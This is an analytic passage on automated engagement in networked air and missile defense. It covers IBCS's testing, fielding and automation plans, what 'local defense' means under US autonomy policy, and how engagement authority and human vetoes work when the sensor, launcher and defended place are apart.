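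At a briefing described in *Lighter, more mobile* (Barone, 2026), John Ferko, who heads strategy and business development for that part of the company, said operators facing an overwhelming attack could decide that "All theatre ballistic missiles are bad" and put that class of target on automatic. He then said that "the system will weapons pair", which could mean that it only assigns an interceptor to each missile, without launching it. But he also said operators would come out of the loop and oversee the automation. Barone describes this as authorization given in advance, with people still in ultimate control. This advance authorization works like the rules in an Aegis ship's doctrine statements.

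Such a rule depends on the software labeling each track correctly. Most people would agree that an incoming ballistic missile is hostile, but the software can mistake another object for one. In 2003, Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified as missiles.

The Army has been less explicit than the company about automatic fire. Williams writes that IBCS can send targeting data to weapons for "automated engagement or rapid-human decision". The passage is about a prototype that traces an enemy missile back to its launch site so that other weapons can attack the site, and it does not explain what a crew may automate. DOT&E's public reports describe the soldiers' role but not the firing modes. Patriot has had an automatic mode for decades, so IBCS, which replaces its control station, can probably offer one too.

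Public sources, mainly statements from the manufacturer, indicate that an automatic engagement mode exists. They do not establish whether the Army lets its crews use the mode, which targets it would cover, or whether soldiers have used it in a live-fire test.

### Plans for more AI and smaller command posts

Northrop Grumman wants to improve the artificial intelligence in IBCS and has begun work on a smaller version of the system called the Adaptive Framework, according to Shephard Media's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System*. The company argues that operators cannot keep up with a large attack that mixes ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones, and that more automation would free them for difficult decisions. It would also let armies use fewer operators. Ferko's example doesn't require machine learning, since a fixed rule about ballistic missiles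 would be enough.

The smaller command posts are a response to the war in Ukraine, where fixed positions often do not survive, according to Ken Todorov, who runs Northrop Grumman's command-and-control division and spoke at the briefing. The company has bought three Infantry Squad Vehicles, light trucks that carry soldiers over rough ground, to demonstrate that IBCS can run on them. A future unit might use four or five of these trucks, or a few along with a larger van. The company is also repackaging the software, which has 5.7 million lines of code in 110 modules, so it can run on many small computers instead of a few large ones.

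A phone app may follow within five years. It would give soldiers on the ground a picture that only command posts have now, but Naval Technology notes open questions about the app's security and about how troops at that level would use so wide a view.

If the company succeeds, a smaller crew, dispersed in moving vehicles, would supervise more automation over radio and satellite links. Those links would matter for safety as well as defense, because a veto has to reach the launcher in time to stop a launch.

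### Early tests and their problems

IBCS had a bad start in operational testing. From March to May 2016, soldiers used it at White Sands and at Fort Bliss, Texas, in what the Army calls a limited user test. They ran the system for three 72-hour periods, did two missile flight tests, and fought simulated battles with real equipment connected to computer models.

The Army required a 90 percent chance that IBCS would run for 72 hours without a failure serious enough to end the mission. DOT&E found a 6 percent chance. If such failures occur at a constant rate, that result means one about every 26 hours, while the requirement allows one about every 680 hours. The EOC by itself ran for up to 16 hours on average before it became ineffective, against a minimum requirement of 446 hours.

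Workstations slowed down or froze during missions, and the median repair took about 13 minutes. In the hypothetical engagement above, the cruise missile reaches the airfield in just over five minutes. For most of the 72-hour periods, the screens showed several false tracks when only one test aircraft was flying. Relays failed repeatedly, and each failure cut operators off from the radar or launcher attached to that relay. IBCS also had trouble exchanging tracks over Link 16. It worked so poorly between levels of command that soldiers could not coordinate effectively with the people with authority to identify and engage targets.

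Soldiers still used IBCS to destroy a ballistic missile and a cruise missile in one exercise on April 8, in the middle of this test, according to the company's announcement in Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Conducts Flight Test of Missile Defense Command System*. A flight test lasts minutes and uses targets the testers have prepared. It can show that the chain from radar to interceptor works, but it shows little about whether the chain will still work on the third day or what operators will see in a crowded sky.

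The Army postponed its production decision and spent years on the software. A second limited user test, again with regular soldiers, ran from July to September 2020, and the testers jammed the network during the flights. On August 13, IBCS tracked two cruise missile targets that flew low through a mountain range, and Patriot missiles destroyed both at almost the same time. A week later, the soldiers intercepted a ballistic missile and a cruise missile. They had three EOCs, two Patriot radars, two Sentinels and four launchers, according to ASDNews' *IBCS Successfully Engages Advanced TBM and Cruise Missile* (2020). DOT&E reported early signs that the system was more reliable and stable than in 2016, but put the full results in a classified report.

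### The 2022 operational test and what followed

The initial operational test, which was supposed to inform the decision on full production, began in August 2021 and ended in October 2022. It included simulated battles, long periods of tracking live aircraft, three missile flight tests and mock cyberattacks. DOT&E considered the test's design adequate to judge whether the system was effective, suitable for service and able to survive an attack. Its conclusions are classified, but it publicly urged the Army to correct deficiencies it had found. In April 2023, the Army approved full-rate production and a conditional release of the equipment to a test battalion in the United States.

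The next campaign, in November 2023, added the Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS), a new radar that covers all directions at once. The computer models of the radar were not ready, and in the following year's edition of *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, DOT&E judged the campaign inadequate to assess effectiveness and again advised correcting the deficiencies from the initial test.

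A follow-on operational test began in June 2025. In its live flight test at White Sands on October 2, soldiers from the 3rd Battalion, 43rd Air Defense Artillery Regiment tracked two maneuvering cruise missiles in what the Army called a contested environment. The first interceptor fired at each missile destroyed it, according to *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025). The Army did not publish the distances, the firing mode or how much warning the crew had.

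The simulated part of the follow-on test mattered more for judging large attacks, because no test range can launch dozens of missiles at once. Problems with the simulations delayed the start, and the Army did not solve all of them. DOT&E therefore postponed its assessment until at least early 2026 and planned to put it in another classified report.

In July 2026, Northrop Grumman announced results from further live firings that the Army carried out in late April. In one, IBCS linked the newest Sentinel radar, the A4, to the Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC), a ground launcher used against cruise missiles and drones. In another, IBCS worked with LTAMDS to classify, engage and intercept a target. The company's release, *Tested and Trusted*, published on WebWire, reports 34 consecutive successful flight tests and 44 intercepts.

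That is a strong record for a complicated network, but it doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. A system that failed one flight test in 12 on average would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing 34 in a row. The count also covers different software versions and combinations of equipment, and includes tests from the period when IBCS could rarely run for three days.

Some of the equipment newly connected to IBCS has had problems. IFPC launchers and the EOC often had communications faults during simulated missions in 2024, according to DOT&E's *Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2 (IFPC Inc 2)*. In its 2024 assessment, LTAMDS was unreliable and took too long to set up and move, so DOT&E rated it not currently suitable for service. Each new radar or launcher extends what IBCS can do but also adds interfaces that the Army has to test.

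### Where IBCS is in service and on order

Poland was the first foreign customer for IBCS. It chose the system in 2017 to control its Patriot force and ordered more in February 2024 for its short-range air defenses. *Poland signs $2.5 billion deal for US air-defense software hub* (Adamowski, 2024) gives the value of the second deal as $2.5 billion. The short-range force is to have about 23 batteries and will use a European missile, the CAMM. Poland declared an initial capability with IBCS in December 2024 and has since declared the system fully operational.

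The US Army has fielded IBCS to forces in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. According to Skelley (2025), in *Center supports battle command system from lab to field*, soldiers from Europe and South Korea were training on it by July 2025, and the Army eventually wants all its Patriot, IFPC and mobile air defense units to have it. The follow-on test was supposed to inform the decision to send IBCS to those two regions. But in October 2025, before the test was complete, Northrop Grumman said production equipment was already on its way there, according to EDR Magazine's *Integrated battle command system proves performance in flight test* (2025).

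The Army plans to use IFPC on Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific, as part of the first stage of a larger missile defense, with IBCS as its command system. It also plans to send two specially configured LTAMDS radars there in fiscal 2027. The testing that supports this early deployment does not cover cybersecurity, and DOT&E says the radars in the test do not represent the production model.

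Northrop Grumman says more than 20 countries have formally expressed interest in IBCS. The company was promoting the system to Australia in September 2026, according to *Northrop Grumman pitches IBCS for Air 6500* (Blenkin, 2026).

### Ukraine's Delta, built from the front line up

Ukraine took nearly the opposite route with Delta, its battlefield management software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* traces Delta to 2016, when volunteers drew a digital map to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. Developers added functions as troops needed them, including live video, secure messaging, friend-or-foe identification, and tools to keep drones out of one another's way. Delta takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, and civilians, who report through a chatbot. Connections to Link 16 and other NATO systems came later.

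The Army started IBCS with its existing radars and launchers, under a central program with formal requirements. CSIS argues that such American programs take too long to reach users and spend too much effort on making old equipment communicate. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll has praised Ukraine's Delta to the Senate for connecting drones, sensors and weapons in a single network.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to IBCS. A map that is several seconds out of date can still help a drone team, but a cruise missile moving at 250 meters per second travels more than a kilometer in five seconds, and an interceptor needs a far more precise position than that. Delta's users could also improve it in daily combat, whereas the Army has had to find faults in IBCS mainly on test ranges and in simulations.

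## What local defense means when sensor, launcher and defended place are apart

A gun that fires automatically to protect the ship it stands on is a local defense. It is less clear whether the term covers an interceptor that launches from one place, uses sensor data from a second and protects a third. The distinction matters in US policy because the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) exempts some automatic weapons from a special senior review if they serve "local defense", but does not define the phrase.

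### Four boundaries with one center

The word "local" refers to four areas: what the defender's sensors can detect, what its weapons can reach, what it is defending, and where the supervisor sits. On a lone destroyer, all four are centered on the ship and move with it, though they differ greatly in size. A radar 15 meters above the water detects a sea-skimming missile about 25 kilometers away, a Phalanx gun reaches about 5 kilometers, the hull is some 150 meters long, and the operator occupies a single seat.

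The case for automatic fire relies on the radar, the gun and the people it defends all being on the same ship. Anything the gun can hit is also close to the radar, and the gun protects the same crew who would have to stop a mistake. They suffer the consequences if it fires at a helicopter about to land on their deck or fails to fire at a real missile.

A ship's local engagement envelope extends as far as the ship can see or its missiles can reach, whichever is shorter. The SM-6 has a range of 370 kilometers, according to CSIS's *Standard Missile-6 (SM-6)*, but a lone ship can use only about the first 25 against a sea-skimming missile unless an aircraft supplies targeting data. The ship can engage high-flying aircraft much farther away, even alone, because its radar horizon for a target at 10,000 meters is more than 400 kilometers away. A long-range missile therefore makes it harder to call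 a ship's defense local, even when the ship isn't connected to a network.

The SM-6 also has its own seeker, so it does not tie up one of the ship's limited number of illuminators. CSIS points out that this permits more engagements at the same time. If the automation is wrong about a whole group of tracks, it can therefore act on more of them before anyone intervenes.

### Five arrangements

Networking can move each boundary separately. The table shows where each boundary lies in five arrangements, starting with the one most like a lone ship's defense.

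| Arrangement | Sensor | Weapon | Defended place | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ship defends itself on a neighbor's track | Neighbor | Own ship | Own ship | Own ship |
| A ship fires to defend its neighbor | Either ship | Firing ship | Neighbor | Firing ship |
| A land launcher defends a base 100 km away | Base or elsewhere | 100 km from the base | Base | Base, launcher or command post |
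| An uncrewed missile vessel fires on outside orders | Usually elsewhere | The vessel | The vessel or other ships | Elsewhere |
| A regional command post pairs any launcher with any place | Anywhere on the network | Any launcher in reach | Any place in the region | Regional command post |

When a ship uses a neighbor's track to defend itself, the sensor is elsewhere, but the launcher and the defended place are still on the ship. Alexander lists this among the benefits of CEC because earlier tracks give self-defense weapons more time against difficult targets. The weapon can still be short-range, so any harm stays near the ship. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001), for example, gives the Sea Sparrow missile a best intercept range of 1.5 to 6.5 kilometers, which it covers in 6 to 25 seconds.

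Phalanx also observes the target independently, which a ship does not do when it engages on remote. The gun's own radar follows both the target and the bullets, so a false track from another ship should leave the gun without a target.

When a ship fires to defend its neighbor, the defended place is separate from the launcher, and the sensor may be too. The ship can use the same type of missile to defend itself or its neighbor. The U.S. Navy's *Standard Missile* (2021) lists fleet area air defense and ship self-defense as the SM-2's two primary missions. In tests that the manufacturer Raytheon announced in October 2014, a cruiser fired SM-6s using a destroyer's data and shot down two low-flying targets, one of them supersonic. Such shared data lets a single ship defend a larger area, according to Seaforces Online's *RIM-174 Standard ERAM*.

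The firing crew can still stop their own weapon, but they are no longer in the same danger as the people it protects. They may not even know whom they are defending. If two ships sail abreast, 2 kilometers apart, their bearings from a missile 25 kilometers ahead differ by less than 5 degrees, and the missile's seeker may not lock onto one of them until near the end of its flight. A rule that allowed automatic fire in self-defense but not in defense of others would be very hard to apply to these ships, and much easier to apply to ships 50 kilometers apart.

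Placing a land launcher 100 kilometers from the base it defends moves the weapon boundary. The launcher still defends a specific place, but the people there may control neither the launcher nor the radar. Missiles for this already exist. CSIS reports that in 2014 the Navy launched two preproduction SM-6s from land and intercepted cruise missile targets flying over land.

A launcher far from the defended base leaves the crew less time to decide. In the earlier IBCS example, a radar at the base detects a cruise missile 38 kilometers away, flying at 250 meters per second. If the defenders want to hit it 10 kilometers out, an interceptor with the SM-6's published speed of 1.03 kilometers per second would need about 10 seconds to get there from the base, but about 97 seconds from 100 kilometers away. The crew would have about 103 seconds to decide with the launcher at the base and about 16 with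 the distant one. A radar 40 kilometers farther forward would raise those 16 seconds to almost three minutes. The shortage of time that is the main reason for automatic fire can therefore come from the defenders' own layout as well as from the speed of the attack.

When an uncrewed vessel fires on orders from elsewhere, its supervisor is not aboard, and usually the sensor isn't either. In September 2021, the Pentagon released a video of an SM-6 launch from *Ranger*, a 59-meter former supply ship converted into a test vessel; Janes reported that the launch probably took place in late 2020. *Ranger* has a bridge for a crew, and Naval News' *What Future Armament and Role Options for the U.S. Navy’s LUSV?* (2021) could not establish whether anyone was aboard. The video shows that such a vessel can carry and launch the missile, but not how people would control it in battle. Popular Science's *The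 US Navy launched a missile from a ghost ship. Wait, what?* raised the unanswered questions of when a person approves the target and whether that person can decline the attack. According to Naval News, the Navy wants its large uncrewed vessels to be able to operate with people in the loop, with people on the loop, or fully autonomously.

A sailor aboard a crewed ship can cut the power to a weapon that goes wrong. On an uncrewed ship, every correction depends on a radio link or on software that stops the weapon when the link fails. If the uncrewed ship fires only to save itself, a correct shot saves equipment, but a mistaken one may kill people. If it fires to protect crewed ships nearby, failing to fire may also kill people, as in ordinary naval defense.

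When a regional command post can pick any launcher to protect any place, all four boundaries move. Unlike a launcher that defends one base, these launchers are not paired with a place in advance. With one launcher and one base, planners can study the ground between them, the air routes that cross it and the radars that cover it. Ten launchers that can each reach 20 places make 200 possible pairings, and 15 radars that could each supply the track raise that to 3,000 combinations. Planners cannot examine each one as carefully, and testers can test only a few in flight.

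It is also hard to identify which weapon is acting autonomously. The launcher only carries out an electronic order, and the software that chose the target may run on several computers at once. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that autonomy may come to lie in a mesh of connected platforms, which would put pressure on policies written around the individual weapon system.

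### Local because of what is under attack

There are two reasonable ways to decide which of these arrangements still count as local defense. The first depends only on the defended place, so defense is local as long as it protects a specific place that is actually under attack, wherever the launcher is.

The argument for this reading is that people accept automatic fire because it can save someone who is about to die. A missile 60 seconds from a barracks is equally dangerous to the soldiers inside whether the interceptor comes from their own perimeter or from a hill 100 kilometers away. If automatic fire is acceptable from the perimeter, it seems arbitrary to forbid it from the hill, especially if the perimeter launcher has run out of interceptors.

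A nearby weapon does not necessarily endanger fewer people than a distant one. A gun at an air base beside a city may scatter its rounds over houses, while an interceptor launched from a ship offshore may fly only over water. Placing the launcher away from the base can also keep the defense working, since an attack that hits the base does not destroy the launcher.

This reading fits the current wording of US policy. In the 2012 version of its directive, the Department of Defense limited local defense to crewed installations and to "onboard defense of manned platforms". Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, says in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that it required the weapon to be in the same place as people who could, for example, shut it down by hand. He says the 2023 revision allows networked defense of an installation even when the weapon is somewhere else. In the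 revision, "local" evidently does not mean that the weapon must be at the place it defends.

This reading of "local" excludes too little. Every shot that a regional command post orders protects a specific place from a specific missile. If each shot counts as local by itself, then the defense of a whole theater is also local, because it consists of many local defenses run from one command post, and the word no longer distinguishes one kind of defense from another.

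A supporter could answer by requiring commanders to list the defended places beforehand and to allow automatic fire only at objects that threaten a listed place. That would rule out a machine that chooses what to protect. It would still leave open how large a "place" may be. An airfield clearly qualifies, but a commander might also list a city or a stretch of coast. Just Security finds a similar gap in the same directive's rules on targets, which let the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a "specific target group" but do not make clear how narrow that group must be.

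It is also less certain that a particular place is "under attack" when the incoming object is far away. A fast object close to a ship and heading toward it has few other possible destinations. When a cruise missile is still 200 kilometers from the coast, a turn of 5 degrees shifts where it arrives by about 17 kilometers. Software can extrapolate the track and identify a threatened place, but the attacker may have planned several turns. Defenders who use a network to fire earlier therefore rely more on a prediction of where the object is going.

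### Local because of what is in danger

Under the other reading, defense stays local only while the danger from firing is also confined to the defended place, or at least to its surroundings.

People accepted automatic fire partly because a mistake could harm only what was nearby. On a lone ship with a gun, nobody had to state this as a separate condition, because the gun's short range guaranteed it. If a networked system without that guarantee is still called "local" defense, it relies on acceptance that people gave for a much smaller risk.

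Published ranges show how much smaller. If a weapon can strike in any direction out to a range r, the area within its reach is

A = πr²,

so doubling the range quadruples the area. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *MK-15 Phalanx CIWS* puts the gun's effective range at 1,625 yards, or 1.5 kilometers, and its maximum at 6,000 yards. The National Research Council gives an outer limit of 5 kilometers and notes that the gun does little good beyond a few. For danger to bystanders the outer limit is the better measure, because a round can still do harm at a distance where it is unlikely to stop a missile. The Navy's fact sheet gives the medium-range SM-2 up to 90 nautical miles, and although it lists no range for the SM-6, CSIS supplies the figure of 370 kilometers.

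| Weapon | Range | Area within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, effective range | 1.5 km | 7 km² |
| Phalanx, outer limit | 5 km | 79 km² |
| Sea Sparrow, best intercept range | 6.5 km | 133 km² |
| SM-2, medium-range version | 167 km | 87,000 km² |
| SM-6 | 370 km | 430,000 km² |

The SM-6 reaches 74 times as far as the gun, so it covers about 5,500 times the area, a circle roughly the size of California.

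Each interceptor flies toward one object, and its 64-kilogram warhead will normally destroy one aircraft at most. The area of that circle matters because it determines how many objects the system could mistake for a target. Suppose friendly and civil aircraft are spread evenly, with one in every 1,000 square kilometers. On average, 0.08 of them would be within the gun's reach and 430 within the missile's. If the software has the same small chance of labeling each one hostile, the expected number of mistakes is 5,500 times as high for the missile. To keep the risk the same as the gun's, the chance of mislabeling each aircraft would have to be 5,500 times smaller.

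That calculation overstates the difference, because a sensible rule ignores objects flying away from the defended place, and a network with many radars may track the rest more accurately. But only a very large improvement would offset a factor in the thousands.

Even when the target is correctly identified, an interceptor that misses can endanger people on the ground. In the SM-6's initial operational tests in 2011, seven of 12 attempted intercepts succeeded, according to CSIS. The Navy has since fixed several causes of the failures, but no missile hits every time. At sea, a missile that misses usually falls into the water. When a launcher defends a base 100 kilometers inland, the missile and its spent booster may fall on people who live between the launcher and the base and have no part in the base or its defense.

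Policy also gives this reading some support. The 2023 directive requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", or else stop or seek further input. It also defines a supervised weapon as one that an operator can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Gallego (2026), a US senator who wrote to the secretary of defense about plans to revise the directive, describes its procedures as ensuring that weapons are "geographically delimited in use". But the limit need not be small. Scharre takes the geographic clause to exclude weapons that are unbounded in time and space. A commander who intends to defend a region the size of California has set a boundary, which would satisfy the clause.

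Taken strictly, the condition about danger would also mean that a lone Aegis ship isn't defending itself locally when it fires an SM-2 at an aircraft 100 kilometers away, even though it uses only its own radar and crew. Following the condition could also make people less safe. An interceptor that hits a missile directly above a base drops wreckage, and perhaps a live warhead, on the people it is defending. Hitting the missile 50 kilometers out over empty sea is safer, but it would fail the condition because the danger then lies entirely outside the defended place.

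A more workable version of the condition would require the danger to stay inside an area that the defenders have marked out and can keep reasonably clear, as in a base defense zone. This version fits the reasons for automatic fire better than the defended-place reading because it preserves the limit on harm as well as the purpose. It also sorts the five arrangements differently. The ship that uses a neighbor's track to fire a short-range weapon passes easily, and a ship that defends a neighbor 2 kilometers away would often pass. For the distant land launcher, the uncrewed vessel and the regional command post, the result depends on where their operators allow interceptors to fly and strike, which the equipment's location does not determine.

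### What a limit on intercepts would cost

Suppose commanders allow the distant launcher to make automatic intercepts only within 20 kilometers of the base. The system may then attack aircraft automatically in an area of about 1,260 square kilometers, or 0.3 percent of the area within the SM-6's range, although the interceptor still has to cross the territory between the launcher and the base.

The crew of a distant launcher cannot wait to see whether the first interceptor hits before firing a second. If the first misses at the edge of the 20-kilometer zone, the cruise missile reaches the base 80 seconds later, but a second interceptor from the same launcher needs about 97 seconds for the trip. The crew would have to launch two at the start, which uses up interceptors faster, or rely on a gun at the base.

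The zone would have to extend about 37 kilometers from the base to allow 10 seconds to check the result of the first shot and time for a second to hit the cruise missile 10 kilometers out. Its area would then be about 4,200 square kilometers, more than three times as large. The first interceptor would have to launch while the missile was still 61 kilometers away, well before a radar at the base could detect it. The forward radar detects the missile at 78 kilometers, which would give the crew a little over a minute to decide on the first shot.

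## Who may order an engagement

In US forces, the authority to order an engagement comes from two sources. Every unit commander has a standing right to defend the unit. To defend a wider area, commanders generally rely on engagement authority, which their superiors delegate and can take back. A lone ship that fires automatically to save itself does so under its captain's right of self-defense, while a theater network operates mostly under delegated authority.

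### From the joint force commander to the firing unit

In a US campaign, engagement authority starts with the joint force commander, who normally delegates it to an area air defense commander, usually the officer whose part of the force supplies most of the air and missile defenses. In a large theater, the area air defense commander may divide the airspace into regions and sectors, each with its own commander. The authority can pass to them, then to a battalion's fire direction center, and then to a single firing unit. The President separately grants the authority to fire the interceptors that protect the United States itself from long-range ballistic missiles.

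The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish engagement authority, the permission to fire, from two lesser permissions. Identification authority lets a commander label a track. Commit authority lets a commander prepare a shot but not fire it, for example by sending a fighter toward an aircraft or telling a missile unit to track it. A joint force commander can therefore let a sector commander prepare to engage but keep the decision to fire for himself or herself, so that a subordinate does not escalate a conflict by accident.

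The level of command that may order an engagement depends on the target and the political situation. In the Joint Chiefs' example, the smallest short-range units may decide to fire at cruise missiles and drones, and missile units may decide to fire at ballistic missiles. Decisions about enemy aircraft normally stay with a sector commander or someone higher. In a region without an active conflict, the area air defense commander may be the only one with authority to engage incoming threats, and only in friendly airspace.

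The label on a track helps determine who may decide to fire at it. If software mislabels an aircraft as a cruise missile, the decision moves from a senior commander to a small crew. If that crew has set the system to fire at cruise missiles automatically, nobody decides whether to fire at that aircraft.

### Asking first, or acting unless told not to

Under centralized control, a firing unit must ask a higher headquarters for permission to engage each track. Commanders normally use this mode for aircraft because it reduces the risk of shooting down friendly ones.

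Under decentralized control, the usual mode, headquarters monitors the firing units and intervenes only to protect friendly aircraft, keep two units from firing at the same target, or distribute targets among them. This is a form of control by negation, in which a subordinate acts unless told not to.

Like that headquarters, the operator of a weapon in automatic mode can only veto a shot. When a human crew runs the weapon, headquarters can object while the crew checks the track and prepares the shot. An automatic system can launch as soon as a track meets its conditions, so under decentralized control the operator and the headquarters above might both have too little time to use their vetoes.

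When a unit loses all contact with headquarters, its commander takes full responsibility and follows the most recent rules and orders. The Joint Chiefs call this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit is on its own, not that a weapon selects its own targets. A Patriot battery can work this way because it has its own radar and control station, but an IBCS launcher cannot if it loses contact with every command post. A command post that loses contact only with headquarters can keep fighting if it still has radars and launchers.

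### Weapons free, tight and hold

Commanders also give standing instructions called weapons control statuses. Under weapons free, units may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under weapons tight, the normal status, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under weapons hold, they may fire only in self-defense or on a superior's order.

The difference between weapons free and weapons tight is especially important for automatic fire because it determines whether the system may fire at unknown tracks. If a friendly aircraft's IFF equipment fails and the software labels the aircraft unknown, an automatic system could fire at it under weapons free but not under weapons tight.

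The area air defense commander sets the status, which can differ by area, weapon and kind of target. According to the Joint Chiefs, US forces generally announce the status by voice and text chat, not over tactical data links. An automatic system that can't receive a change of status another way will follow the old one until somebody changes its settings.

For a particular target, a commander can order a unit to engage, cease fire or hold fire. "Cease fire" stops the firing sequence but lets missiles already in flight continue to the target. "Hold fire" is an emergency order, and the unit must also stop missiles in flight if it technically can. Anyone who designs a veto for an automatic system has to decide whether it means "cease fire" or "hold fire".

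### The right to defend a unit

The US standing rules of engagement, issued in 2005, state that unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation to exercise unit self-defense" (Department of Defense, 2023). The right applies when someone commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent, which includes the threat of imminent force. Superiors may limit the force used to accomplish a mission, but not a commander's right of unit self-defense. The department released the rules under the Freedom of Information Act, with classified passages removed.

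Unit self-defense also covers "other US military forces in the vicinity", so a captain does not need special permission to protect a nearby American warship. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a US Army handbook for military lawyers, distinguishes this from collective self-defense, which protects designated foreign forces or foreign civilians and their property. Only the president or the secretary of defense can authorize collective self-defense.

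In the earlier example, a tanker is ten miles from a destroyer. If the tanker is a US Navy supply ship, the destroyer's captain can probably defend it as a US force in the vicinity, although the public definitions give no distance for "vicinity". If it is a foreign merchant ship, the captain needs authority from Washington, which the mission orders may already include. The missile, the radar track and the interceptor could be identical in both cases, so software that chooses what to defend would need data on whose ship it is as well as where the missile is going.

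The same problem arises on land when a network crosses borders. A US launcher protecting a Polish airfield with no Americans nearby would need authority for collective self-defense or orders that cover the airfield. Countries also understand self-defense differently, and some join coalitions on condition that their forces stay out of certain operations. NATO says in its public *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* that it does not intend to restrict commanders' authority over their own resources. The current edition, *AJP-3.3.5*, adds AWACS radar aircraft to the list of identification authorities. A common air picture therefore does not give every ally the same permission to fire.

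In war, once the proper US authority has declared an enemy force hostile, units may attack its members because of who they are, without waiting for a hostile act. An automatic self-defense rule responds to behavior, such as flying fast toward the ship. A rule based on a declaration could also cover an enemy aircraft that is flying away. Such a rule depends much more on identifying the aircraft correctly, and it provides less of the protection that comes from firing only at recognizable attacks.

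Some military lawyers dispute how the standing rules describe self-defense. Gary Corn argues in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense* that the rules rest on a mistaken idea of it. He treats members of the armed forces as agents of the state, not as independent actors. In his view, even a captain who defends the ship uses public authority, so contrasting a captain's right with delegated power is misleading. The two still differ in practice, because a captain has this authority permanently and directly, whereas delegated engagement authority may cover only certain targets, places or periods.

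The captain has the right to decide whether to fire in self-defense. A separate US policy on autonomous weapons covers whether a machine may fire without an order for each shot.

### One track in two arrangements

The two kinds of authority lead to different decisions about similar missiles. In the first case, a US warship uses a short-range Sea Sparrow to defend itself against a missile flying at 300 meters per second. The ship's radar detects the missile 25 kilometers away, 84 seconds before impact. The Sea Sparrow is to intercept it 6.5 kilometers out, about 22 seconds before impact. If the Sea Sparrow averages 650 meters per second, roughly twice the speed of sound, it takes 10 seconds to fly that far. It must therefore launch about 32 seconds before impact, which gives the crew at most 52 seconds after detection to stop an automatic launch.

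The second case is the earlier example of a launcher that uses a forward radar to defend an airfield 100 kilometers away. The radar detects the cruise missile 312 seconds before it arrives, and the interceptor must launch 137 seconds before arrival, which leaves at most 175 seconds for a veto.

| Moment | Ship defends itself | Distant launcher defends an airfield |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Captain approves the automatic rule | Joint force commander approves the defense plan; area air defense commander delegates authority; a commander who holds it approves the automatic rule |
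| Detection | 84 seconds before impact | 312 seconds before arrival |
| Who may say yes to a manual shot | Captain, or an officer acting for the captain | Whoever holds engagement authority for cruise missiles |
| Who may say no to an automatic shot | Captain or watch team | Command post operator, or any commander above in the chain |
| Last launch time | 32 seconds before impact | 137 seconds before arrival |
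| After launch | Crew, if the missile can be stopped | Operator or a superior, if the missile can be stopped |

On the ship, the captain can approve the rule, watch it work and switch it off. A superior cannot take away the right of self-defense but can warn the captain that an approaching object is friendly, in which case there is no attack to defend against.

In theater defense, several people may have to approve an engagement before the attack, and any of several may veto it once the attack is under way. The extra time helps only if the software waits, because if it launches an interceptor 10 seconds after the radar detects the missile, nobody will have the full 175 seconds to object. A rule could delay the launch until the last useful moment, but the defender would then lose the chance of an earlier intercept and perhaps of a second shot.

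An airfield's commander may have no authority over the launchers that defend it. According to the U.S. Air Force, a base commander with delegated authority can run short-range defenses inside the base defense zone. If one of the base's weapons can also engage theater-level targets, the area air defense commander may take tactical control of it. Defenses from other services may be under a different chain of command from the start. In *No Base Is Safe*, Air University warns that systems such as IBCS may never arrive "under the same authority" as the air units they could protect.

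To protect the airfield 100 kilometers away, the launcher's crew would more naturally rely on delegated engagement authority, which a superior can limit or withdraw, than on its own right of unit self-defense. If US forces are at the airfield, the crew might argue that those forces are "in the vicinity", but this is a weak basis for routine defense at that distance.

### Does a shared picture move decisions up or down?

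Some people expect networks to centralize decisions. Senior commanders delegated partly because they could not see enough of the battle in time, and a shared air picture partly solves that problem. The Joint Chiefs lend this view some support by advising a control center to keep engagement authority if it can manage the battle adequately, given the threat and the complexity of the engagements. A better picture makes that more feasible, and commanders have good reasons to keep authority over engagements that could hit friendly aircraft or widen a war.

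But a headquarters that can see the whole battle may not have time to make every decision in it. If an officer takes 20 seconds to approve each shot, the 175 seconds in the airfield example are enough for only eight missiles. For ballistic missile defense, where time is especially short, the Joint Chiefs recommend delegating the authority to engage to the lowest practical level.

In *Counterair Operations* (2019), the U.S. Air Force warns that modern displays let senior commanders direct individual missions, but that this is seldom appropriate in the fight for control of the air. It quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on the war in Afghanistan after 2001. Technology cut the time needed to connect sensors with weapons, in some cases from hours to minutes, but too many people took part in approving targets, and some moving targets escaped. Lambeth writes that senior leaders often intervened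 "simply because they could". Those were mostly attacks on ground targets, so the comparison with air defense is imperfect. An air defense crew usually has even less time for approval, but may also be more likely to fire on a friendly aircraft by mistake.

A shared picture can also support the opposite conclusion, that junior commanders can make more decisions because they know more. The Air Force notes that when combat identification is difficult, a control and reporting center, which manages a sector of airspace, may be the lowest level that can order engagements. If a network gives units below the center better identification data, there is less reason to keep that authority at a higher level.

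In *Distributed Judgment* (2026), the Mitchell Institute, an American air power research group, argues that successful air campaigns combined closely shared information with decentralized decisions. Its examples include the Battle of Britain, an air defense campaign. These victories show that commanders can share information without centralizing every decision, but they do not prove that decentralization caused them. The U.S. Air Force now calls its approach "Centralized Command-Distributed Control-Decentralized Execution" in *Command and Control*.

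Both arguments depend on everyone having the same picture. The Joint Chiefs caution that units may see different identification data because their data links and displays differ. They also describe the overall picture at headquarters as near real time "at best". That picture can help a senior commander set priorities even when it is too slow or incomplete for judging a single shot.

### When software uses delegated authority everywhere

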